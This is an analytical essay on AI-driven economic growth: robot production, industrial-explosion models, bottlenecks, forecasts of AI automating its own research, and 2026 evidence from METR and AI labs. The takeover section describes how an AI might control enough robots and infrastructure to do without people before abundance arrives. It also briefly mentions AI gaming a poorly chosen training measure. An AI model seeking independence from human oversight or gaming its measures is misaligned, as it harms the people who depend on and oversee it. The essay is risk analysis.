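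Starting from five million robots is also generous, because most of them are arms that do a narrow job in a fixed place. If we count only humanoids and start from 16,000, about one year's production, we need 17.7 doublings. This lower starting number adds more than eight years if the doubling time stays at one year, but only about seven months if the doubling time halves after every three doublings, because the later doublings are short. The rate of improvement therefore matters more than the number of robots at the start.

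### A check against the whole economy

To grow, an automated economy has to build more mines, power stations, steel mills and roads as well as more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, therefore uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these, Binder calculates how fast the whole system could grow if machines did all the work but production methods stayed as they were in 2017.

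In the simplest form of the calculation, each industry's output has to cover three needs:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists the output of every industry, *Ax* is what industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital and *gBx* is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. The maximum growth rate is the highest *g* for which the equation can hold. Suppose there is only one industry, and each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement machinery. The other 40 cents can go into new capital. If it takes 70 cents of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, then *g* = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and output doubles in about 1.2 years.

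These numbers are invented, but Binder's result for the real economy is similar. The table gives doubling times calculated from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row adds an obstacle to those in the rows above it.

| Obstacle added | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
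| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume roughly half of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Two quite different methods give an estimate of about a year, or two to three years if people also enjoy some of the growth. The methods are not fully independent, because both use American data on how much capital industry needs.

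These are rates for an economy already reorganised around building machines. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today, but it would make up 17% in the fastest-growing version. In a later essay in the series, Binder models the change industry by industry, using energy production as a measure of the economy's size. In this model, energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation. With realistic construction delays and rates of saving, doubling would take about four or five years.

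If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes six months to become useful, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second only 2.3. If later doublings took two years each, output would reach ten times today's level after a little over nine years. Binder likewise thinks it would take about a decade to give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American, which would require more than ten times today's physical output.

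Consumption would rise less than output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If they consumed only half and invested the rest, a tenfold rise in output would raise consumption about sixfold. In the first years, investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise before they fall.

All these figures are based on the assumption that AI can already do the work. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

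### Minerals and energy

Another objection is that cheap robots would make other resources scarce. Factories need metals and fuel, whose prices would soar if demand doubled every year. Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found new deposits, used less or switched to other materials. But no past economy doubled every year, so this record is only partly reassuring.

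In Binder's calculation, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings. But mining is only about 1% of output, so costlier metals would lower the annual growth rate only from 79% to about 77%.

Oil is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil, so the world would need another source of energy well before the economy grew tenfold. Coal could last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Solar or nuclear power at the costs projected for 2030 would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 17 or 18. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was far too little after a reader objected.

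Solar panels also have to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Today's panels take about a year to do this, and one of Davidson and Hadshar's readers argued that a solar-powered factory therefore couldn't double any faster. In an essay on cheap power, Binder answers that manufacturers design panels to last 25 years, and that thin panels lasting one year would make more sense in an economy that doubled every few months. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, such a system might generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. It would need a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, so it wouldn't help with the first few doublings.

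### Permits, construction and supply chains

A factory that takes two years to build contributes nothing for two years, and the faster the economy grows, the more that delay costs. If capital could grow at a rate *k* without delays, then with a delay of *τ* years its actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *k* · e^(−*gτ*).

Suppose *k* is 0.8, which means that output doubles in about ten months without construction delays. A one-year delay cuts the growth rate *g* to 0.49 and lengthens the doubling time to 17 months, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 22 months. Slow construction therefore reduces growth a lot, but not to ordinary rates, because builders can start more projects at once. If mines take three years to open while the rest of the economy doubles annually, miners have to plan for eight times today's demand.

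Robot builders also need permission from regulators. Binder's faster scenarios assume no time spent waiting for it, only physical delays such as concrete setting, which seems unrealistic for most democracies. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, find that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months in China but usually takes two years or more elsewhere. Binder agrees that regulation will slow deployment but doubts that it could stop deployment, because robot builders could move to a more permissive place and become enormously rich there. A worldwide halt is therefore unlikely, but people in a cautious country might wait much longer for their share of the goods.

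Individual parts could run short too. A humanoid needs reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière count six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones in a typical robot. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so even if every one went into a humanoid, manufacturers could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers require less precision than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if demand surged.

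Chips may be harder. A reader of Binder's series suggested that advanced semiconductor plants might be the main bottleneck because they are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted that the problem could be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables. A part that makes up a small share of total cost can still limit production if nothing else can replace it.

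### Robots in late 2026

Robot production shows no sign of an industrial explosion so far. Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and 59% of them were in China. The International Federation of Robotics expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which is steady growth but far slower than doubling every year.

Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They warn against extrapolating this trend, because most humanoids can't do much useful work and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume* (DCNews, 2026) reports that the federation counts only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional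 use. Customers bought many of those to generate training data, and carmakers testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten.

Companies are struggling to manufacture humanoid robots. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's Optimus will be among the company's hardest products to mass-produce, because nearly all its parts are new and have no existing supply chain, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026). Bank of America still expects deliveries of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

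Binder thinks better AI would be enough to make these machines useful. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-pronged hooks, so crude hardware can do skilled work if a capable mind controls it. AI can already fold laundry and assemble boxes with simple grippers. But although AI produces original mathematical proofs, it still can't replace a factory worker. Davidson and Hadshar's ordering predicts this gap, and nobody knows how long it will last.

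Even after a breakthrough in robotics, it would take years to produce robots in large numbers. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their estimate leaves out robots that help to build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves. Still, even 10 million robots a year would be few compared with 3.5 billion workers.

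### What robots may not make cheap

Some things would remain scarce. Robots can build more houses, but they can't fit everyone's house in the centre of the same city. People may also want human nurses, teachers or singers, whose time would become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Binder accepts this but argues that such scarcity doesn't limit physical production, because an economy can build more steel mills whether or not it automates babysitting.

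This is convincing as a prediction of abundant food, housing, energy and medicine, but less so as a prediction of whether people would feel rich. A family could own ten times as many things and still be unable to afford the home it wanted or a human carer for an elderly parent.

A few tasks that machines can't do would not stop the boom either. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could switch to it, and output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. That would pass the tenfold mark, provided that people can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it.

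### Faster building could also bring takeover sooner

Davidson and Hadshar see risks as well as benefits in faster industrial growth. They note that many routes to AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster growth could let AI overthrow humanity sooner. It could also give a leading country a decisive military advantage over the others.

An AI would probably need far fewer robots to do without people than it would take to make everyone rich. It would only have to keep its own chips, power stations and supply chains running, whereas abundance means supplying more than eight billion people. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI needs 20 million capable robots to be independent and that abundance takes 3.5 billion. If there are five million robots at the start and the number doubles every year, the AI could do without people after two years, and abundance would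 arrive after 9.5. If the doubling time instead halved after every three doublings, the AI could still do without people after two years, but abundance would arrive after 5.3.

Faster improvement narrows the gap in this example but doesn't reverse the order. In the years between, people would depend on AI-run factories for a growing share of what they consume, while the AI would depend less and less on people.

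## Will AI spread through the economy before it automates its own research?

A robot economy needs AI that can run it, and that AI could arrive when the world is already rich or when it is still much like today's. AI companies are trying both to automate their own research and to sell AI workers to everyone else. Whether abundance comes before dangerous concentrations of power depends largely on which they achieve first.

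If AI automates its own research first, it could become far more capable while most people's lives stay the same. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a scenario in which ten million digital researchers in a data centre improve the algorithms they run on. Less than a year later, there are 300 million AIs, all smarter than people. A single company could then have 10 or 100 times the brainpower of today's whole scientific community before AI had put many people out of work, and world output per person might still be close to $25,700.

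If AI spreads through the economy before it automates its own research, or at the same time, growth speeds up while AI is still near human ability. People would see AI take over ordinary jobs years before it could outwit a government. According to 80,000 Hours, those who expect this path tend to be economists. They think the change will take 5 to 20 years, and they worry more about humans gradually losing influence than about a sudden takeover. Those who expect AI to automate its own research first predict an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months.

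### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for the second path in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They were responding to the heads of the leading AI companies, who tend to describe scientific discovery as AI's main economic benefit.

Erdil and Barnett note that American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Research funded by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that publicly funded research contributed about as much again. Together, the two kinds of research account for only a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques.

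They then compare the effects of adding a little more labour and a little more research. In the United States, 10% more labour raises output by about 6%. They estimate that 10% more research raises it by about 1.2%, a fifth as much. Even if research caused all the growth in efficiency, which they consider an unsupported assumption, the figure would be only about 3%. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. AI would therefore raise output most by automating ordinary work. Companies also have less reason to automate research because much of its benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it.

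Erdil and Barnett think a technology that only automated research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they argue that automating everything else would add more.

They also doubt that research will be easy to automate. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, such as writing articles and applying for grants, required only abstract reasoning. Just one of the five most important tasks qualified. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They found a similar pattern when they had an AI model sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. By the time AI can do all of this, they argue, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

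If AI spreads through the economy before it automates its own research, several waves of automation would disrupt the labour market before AI caused explosive growth or rapid scientific progress. Voters cared little about AI in 2025, but Erdil and Barnett expect these waves to change public opinion profoundly.

### Most of the value need not come first

Critics of the essay replied that it mainly shows where most of AI's economic value will come from, not what will happen first. Suppose automating AI research is worth $100 billion a year and automating all other work is worth $50 trillion. Companies could still automate AI research in 2028 and not finish automating the rest of the economy until 2040.

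The argument about tasks does bear on which comes first, but medical science, which involves physical work such as preparing tissue samples, is a poor guide to AI research. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so clumsy robots wouldn't hold them up. The part of the argument that still applies is that AI research takes long projects, coordination and good judgement about what to try, and AI may acquire these abilities slowly.

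There are also reasons to expect AI research to be automated unusually early:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even if the first capable AI workers are expensive to run.
- Research tolerates mistakes. A researcher with nine bad ideas and one brilliant one is valuable, but nobody wants a surgeon like that.
- Few laws require a human to do the work.
- AI companies know this job better than any other, and they have years of internal records to train on.

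The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, adds that AI research is easy to score. Patel agrees with the sceptics that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. The latest systems can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. AI has done best where a computer can check the answer, and AI research has many such checks, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Better learning methods tend to help with many tasks. The Transformer, for example, came out of work on translation. Narrow progress in AI research could therefore produce AI that is good at everything else.

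One of Patel's critics objected that most of the work is in choosing the right measure, because AI learns to game a bad one. Patel answers that the known ways to improve training data are mostly better filtering and better artificial examples, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This answer addresses the supply of data better than it addresses gaming, and a company that optimised the wrong score very quickly might not notice the mistake for some time.

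The mathematical results are evidence against Erdil and Barnett's prediction that AI will spread through the economy before it automates its own research, because AI reached the top of a research field before it could do most office jobs. This evidence is weaker if AI research is more like running a laboratory than proving theorems.

Governments that fear their rivals would also have a reason to automate research in AI, chip design, hacking and weapons before consumer industries, even if doing so added little to national output. So even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where most future wealth will come from, control could be lost before that wealth arrives.

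### When better software pays for itself

Automating research would have much less effect on whether abundance or concentrated power comes first if progress then continued at its old pace. The argument for a software-only intelligence explosion depends on whether, as 80,000 Hours puts it, doubling the research effort on AI algorithms while keeping the number of chips the same would at least double the algorithms' quality.

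If twice as many digital researchers make the software twice as good, the same chips can then run the equivalent of twice as many researchers, who double its quality again in no more time than before. If they make it less than twice as good, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, call the number of software doublings that come from doubling the total research effort *r*. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. More exactly, each doubling takes

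2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here *p* measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once, and is about 0.3. If *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. If *r* = 0.8, each takes about 5% more.

Their central estimate is 1.2. They start from data on programs that recognise images and adjust it step by step.

| Evidence or adjustment | Estimate of *r* |
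|---|---|
| Efficiency gains in training image-recognition programs | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines that suit new methods | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. For instance, the second row doubles the estimate, a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead lowers the final answer to about 1.0, the threshold. Davidson and Houlden know the evidence is weak, and they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

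They also have to estimate how much faster software would improve when AI first took over the research. They imagine an AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which makes 900 times as much research labour. They guess that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median guess of 8 times.

From these inputs, they estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years' worth. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely keep a story coherent, from the first ChatGPT. This time, progress would start from AI that already matches the researchers who build it.

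With the model's median values, software doubles every 11 days at first. The doublings get slightly faster for about 12 weeks, then slow down because the software is approaching its limits. Over the whole year, AI makes a little over three years' worth of progress. Nearly all of the gain comes from the initial eightfold jump rather than later acceleration. The model assumes that nobody pauses to understand or test what the AI has built, so a cautious company would go more slowly.

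### Experiments need chips

Erdil and Barnett's main objection to a software-only intelligence explosion is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Both the computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have recently grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests experiments matter. A million brilliant researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

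How much this slows them depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If thought and experiments count equally, a standard formula for total research input is

*R* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

*L* is research labour and *C* is computing power, both measured relative to today. Davidson and Houlden assume that *σ* is 1, which makes the formula *R* = √(*LC*). Erdil and Barnett point to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. This difference has a very large effect on *R* when labour multiplies and computing power stays fixed.

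| Research labour | Research input if *σ* = 1 | Research input if *σ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.7 times |
| 900 times | 30 times | 4.5 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0 times |

With the lower value, even an infinite number of researchers could do at most five times as much research, so the eightfold jump in Davidson and Houlden's median estimate would be impossible. If the initial jump is twofold, progress in their model is only about as fast as today, because they attribute half of past progress to software and half to computing power.

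Epoch AI estimates that the explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software and hardware together have recently delivered about a tenfold gain each year, so the explosion would amount to less than a year of progress at the recent rate.

But nobody has measured *σ* well for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett admit, and an estimate from factories may not apply. A worker can't assemble a car without tools, whereas a researcher with few chips can run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and make fewer mistakes. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would progress only 40% more slowly. Five researchers in another survey guessed that full automation would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. These researchers know the work, but their guesses may be unreliable because none of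 them has worked with 900 times as many colleagues.

Erdil and Barnett also observe that programming tools and laboratory equipment have automated much of research without causing explosive progress. This is weaker evidence about full automation than it seems, because people still had to do the rest of the work, and people can't copy themselves or work all night. Those limits may have slowed research, and full automation would remove them.

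The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Since the threshold is 1, that puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, below Davidson and Houlden's range, though the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for the loop to sustain itself, and attributes the uncertainty to weak data and badly specified models. A company could learn a good deal by giving some research teams much less computing power and measuring how far they fell behind.

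If a shortage of chips limits AI progress, AI can still speed up that progress by helping to make more of them. Its owners sell its work, spend the revenue on chips and use the chips to train and run more AI. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than for the software one. AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. The loop depends on the wider economy, because customers have to buy the AI's work and chip factories need machines, power and materials. Economic growth and AI's abilities would then rise together, much as Erdil and Barnett expect.

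### Erdil and Kokotajlo compare forecasts

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, discussed these questions with Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) found that they agreed on more than he had expected. They differed most on whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%.

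Erdil attributed the gap to the software-only intelligence explosion. For AI to make something like ten years of progress in six months on a fixed stock of chips, software would have to improve by many factors of ten before the process stalled. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to be very confident in this, and gave it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years.

Kokotajlo's forecast has two steps. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects, with less confidence, that progress will accelerate a lot afterwards. AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn the same thing, would then disappear quickly. The chance of both steps happening can be above 50% only if each step is likely. For example, if the chance of such an acceleration after automation were 70%, the chance of automation in time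 would have to be at least 71%.

Kokotajlo had recently become more pessimistic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the explosion seems to be coming in 2027 "after all". He said this shortly after the evaluator METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was already about twice as fast as in earlier years.

Erdil's median date for full automation of the economy is 2040. For 2027 he predicted AI that can beat any video game on Steam (a large online game shop) and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Those abilities would be impressive, but running a steel mill would require far more.

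Erdil's forecast makes early danger less likely without making early abundance likely. If output per person grew by 7% a year until 2040, more than twice the usual rate, it would be about two and a half times today's level when full automation arrived. People would be much richer, and they would have had over a decade of visible change to react to, but most of a tenfold rise would still lie ahead. Erdil also leaves a one-in-five chance that the more dangerous order begins within a few years. Both men thought the situation serious enough to need a sensible plan.

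### The speed of institutions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower transition than either of them. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people and organisations adopt it, not that it is unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species with a will of its own.

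On this account, researchers invent a technology, companies turn it into products, and then people and institutions change how they work. Better AI speeds up the earlier stages much more than the last. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan predicts that the large effects will take "decades, not months or years".

Narayanan's main example is software engineering, where companies have adopted AI fastest. AI already writes most of the code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the job into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility when something breaks. AI has reduced the time spent on writing. If writing code took no time and the other parts took as long as before, an engineer would produce one and a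 half times as much. In practice, the other parts have grown to fill the time saved.

Patel would reply that today's AI lacks abilities that later AI will have. An AI that could also decide what to build and check the result would not leave two-thirds of the job to people. Narayanan thinks someone would still have to be accountable. That seems right for hospitals and banks, whose customers and regulators will insist on it, but less certain for a new company built around AI from the start.

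In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates how long AI will take to actually do half of knowledge jobs once it is able to do 90% of them. He gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them. AI has spread faster so far, and a very capable AI might organise its own adoption.

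Slow adoption delays growth more than it delays danger. This is Kokotajlo's point about separate delays: an AI company could set off an intelligence explosion in its own laboratory while the rest of the economy was still learning to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, but this scenario combines the slow adoption of the first with the intelligence explosion of the second. It makes abundance less likely to come before dangerous concentrations of power than fast adoption would.

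Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to AI researchers in Seoul, that his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, perhaps because AI starts to improve itself. He takes self-improvement seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

In a note that September, Narayanan explained why automating research tasks might change less than people expect. Researchers can hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify. People would still do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to write down, so they would continue to set the pace. More research also doesn't always mean more progress. By most measures, science as a whole has been slowing down even as individual scientists produce more. If every laboratory relies on similar AI models, their ideas may also become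 more alike. In Davidson and Houlden's model, these effects would lower both the initial jump and *r*.

Narayanan also sees the human bottleneck as a safeguard, because people who still have to take part in the research can notice when something goes wrong. He accepts that a company could remove the bottleneck by letting AI build its successor entirely on its own, and he thinks regulators should concentrate on that step.

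## What do the data up to late 2026 show?

AI does a growing share of the AI research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though people still take part. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on that share, and an outside evaluator inspected Anthropic. The figures show AI's abilities improving very quickly while the economy grows at its usual pace.

### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task in a large set would take a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts how often an AI will succeed at tasks of different lengths. In a standard form of that curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

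*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the AI has a 50% chance of success, and *β* sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Task length is measured by how long a person would take, so an AI with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing work that would take a person ten hours, however long the AI takes.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. World output grew by 5 or 6% over the same period. The two growth rates are not directly comparable, because an AI that can do tasks 27 times as long isn't necessarily worth 27 times as much. Still, AI can improve enormously on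 METR's tasks while the world economy grows at a normal rate.

Estimates for the longest tasks are less reliable. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the set in use in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the human time for the rest.

AI is also much weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. In November METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but notes that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

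### Half the time or four times in five

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents finish tasks without human help, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need. OpenAI's researchers gave the agents these tasks as part of their own work, not as a test. Fitting METR's curve to these estimates gives rough time horizons for real research.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
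|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length of task at 50% success (fitted) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length of task at 80% success (fitted) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of task that AI completes 50% of the time doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. The length that it completes 80% of the time, called the 80% horizon, barely changed. That last row is an extrapolation well beyond the two groups of tasks, but a more detailed analysis gives a similar answer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for vague or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. It also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Horizons extrapolated from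 test scores are 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

Some of that gap is unsurprising, because METR's human times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. The tasks at OpenAI also change from month to month, so if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, success rates will understate the progress.

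The difference between the two horizons matters for whether abundance or danger comes first, because mistakes are far easier to tolerate in research than in a hospital or power station. If AI keeps getting better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable, it will probably speed up AI research well before it can run the industries that abundance requires.

Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but only 35% of the time at launching that training and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents still rarely did high-level planning.

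Researchers are nevertheless using agents heavily. In June, agents at OpenAI did less work than people did, measured in working time, but by September they did 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour. The median researcher's use rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that October rate would total $600,000, more than six times American output per person. OpenAI's own costs may be much lower, but few ordinary employers would pay $600,000 a year to assist one worker. This fits Kokotajlo's suggestion that AI could become useful for strategically important work while still too expensive for most jobs.

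### Is AI research itself speeding up?

Over 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR information about its training and computing use, test results from unreleased models, and interviews with its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured progress with Anthropic's own index of test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very unsure of that number. If it is right, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the earlier rate.

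Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the company wouldn't necessarily progress 12 times as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work would take 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5 of the original time, so the company would progress only about twice as fast.

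There are also reasons to doubt the twofold estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the faster pace. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

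Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the latest model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

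OpenAI's evidence is mixed. Its internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The two indices use different tests, so the difference may mean little. OpenAI also tracks *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text before developers train it for particular uses. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and recent models choose among fewer than about 2.2. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that progress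 on this measure accelerated steeply in 2026, but that OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation.

The evidence suggests that AI is probably speeding up research at one leading company, perhaps twofold, while people still direct the work. It doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which a software-only intelligence explosion requires.

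### Twelve signs of economic takeoff

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether AI was about to make economic growth rise rapidly, and concluded that it was not. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* combines three of these tests with other measures in a Takeoff Tracker of 12 indicators, drawn largely from American data. These were the results in June 2026.

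| Indicator | What a takeoff would do to it | Evidence of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Raise it, and keep raising it | Neutral: near its historical average |
| Growth in total factor productivity (output not explained by more labour or capital) | Raise it | Neutral: no break |
| Growth in output per hour of labour | Raise it | Neutral: no break |
| Ten-year interest rate after inflation | Raise it, as people expecting riches save less | Neutral: high but not exceptional |
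| Capital's share of income | Push it towards 100% | Strong: still rising |
| Capital's share in electronics, including suppliers | Push it towards 100% | Neutral: flat or falling slightly |
| Highest such share in any industry | Push it towards 100% | Neutral: below its earlier peak |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Raise it | Mild: back to its level of the early 2000s |
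| Software as a share of software and research capital | Raise it | Mild: rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Raise it | Strong: still rising |
| Growth in energy use | Raise it | Neutral: near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Raise it | Mild: slightly above average |

The lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence of takeoff. The IMF's October forecast of ordinary world growth for 2026 doesn't suggest otherwise.

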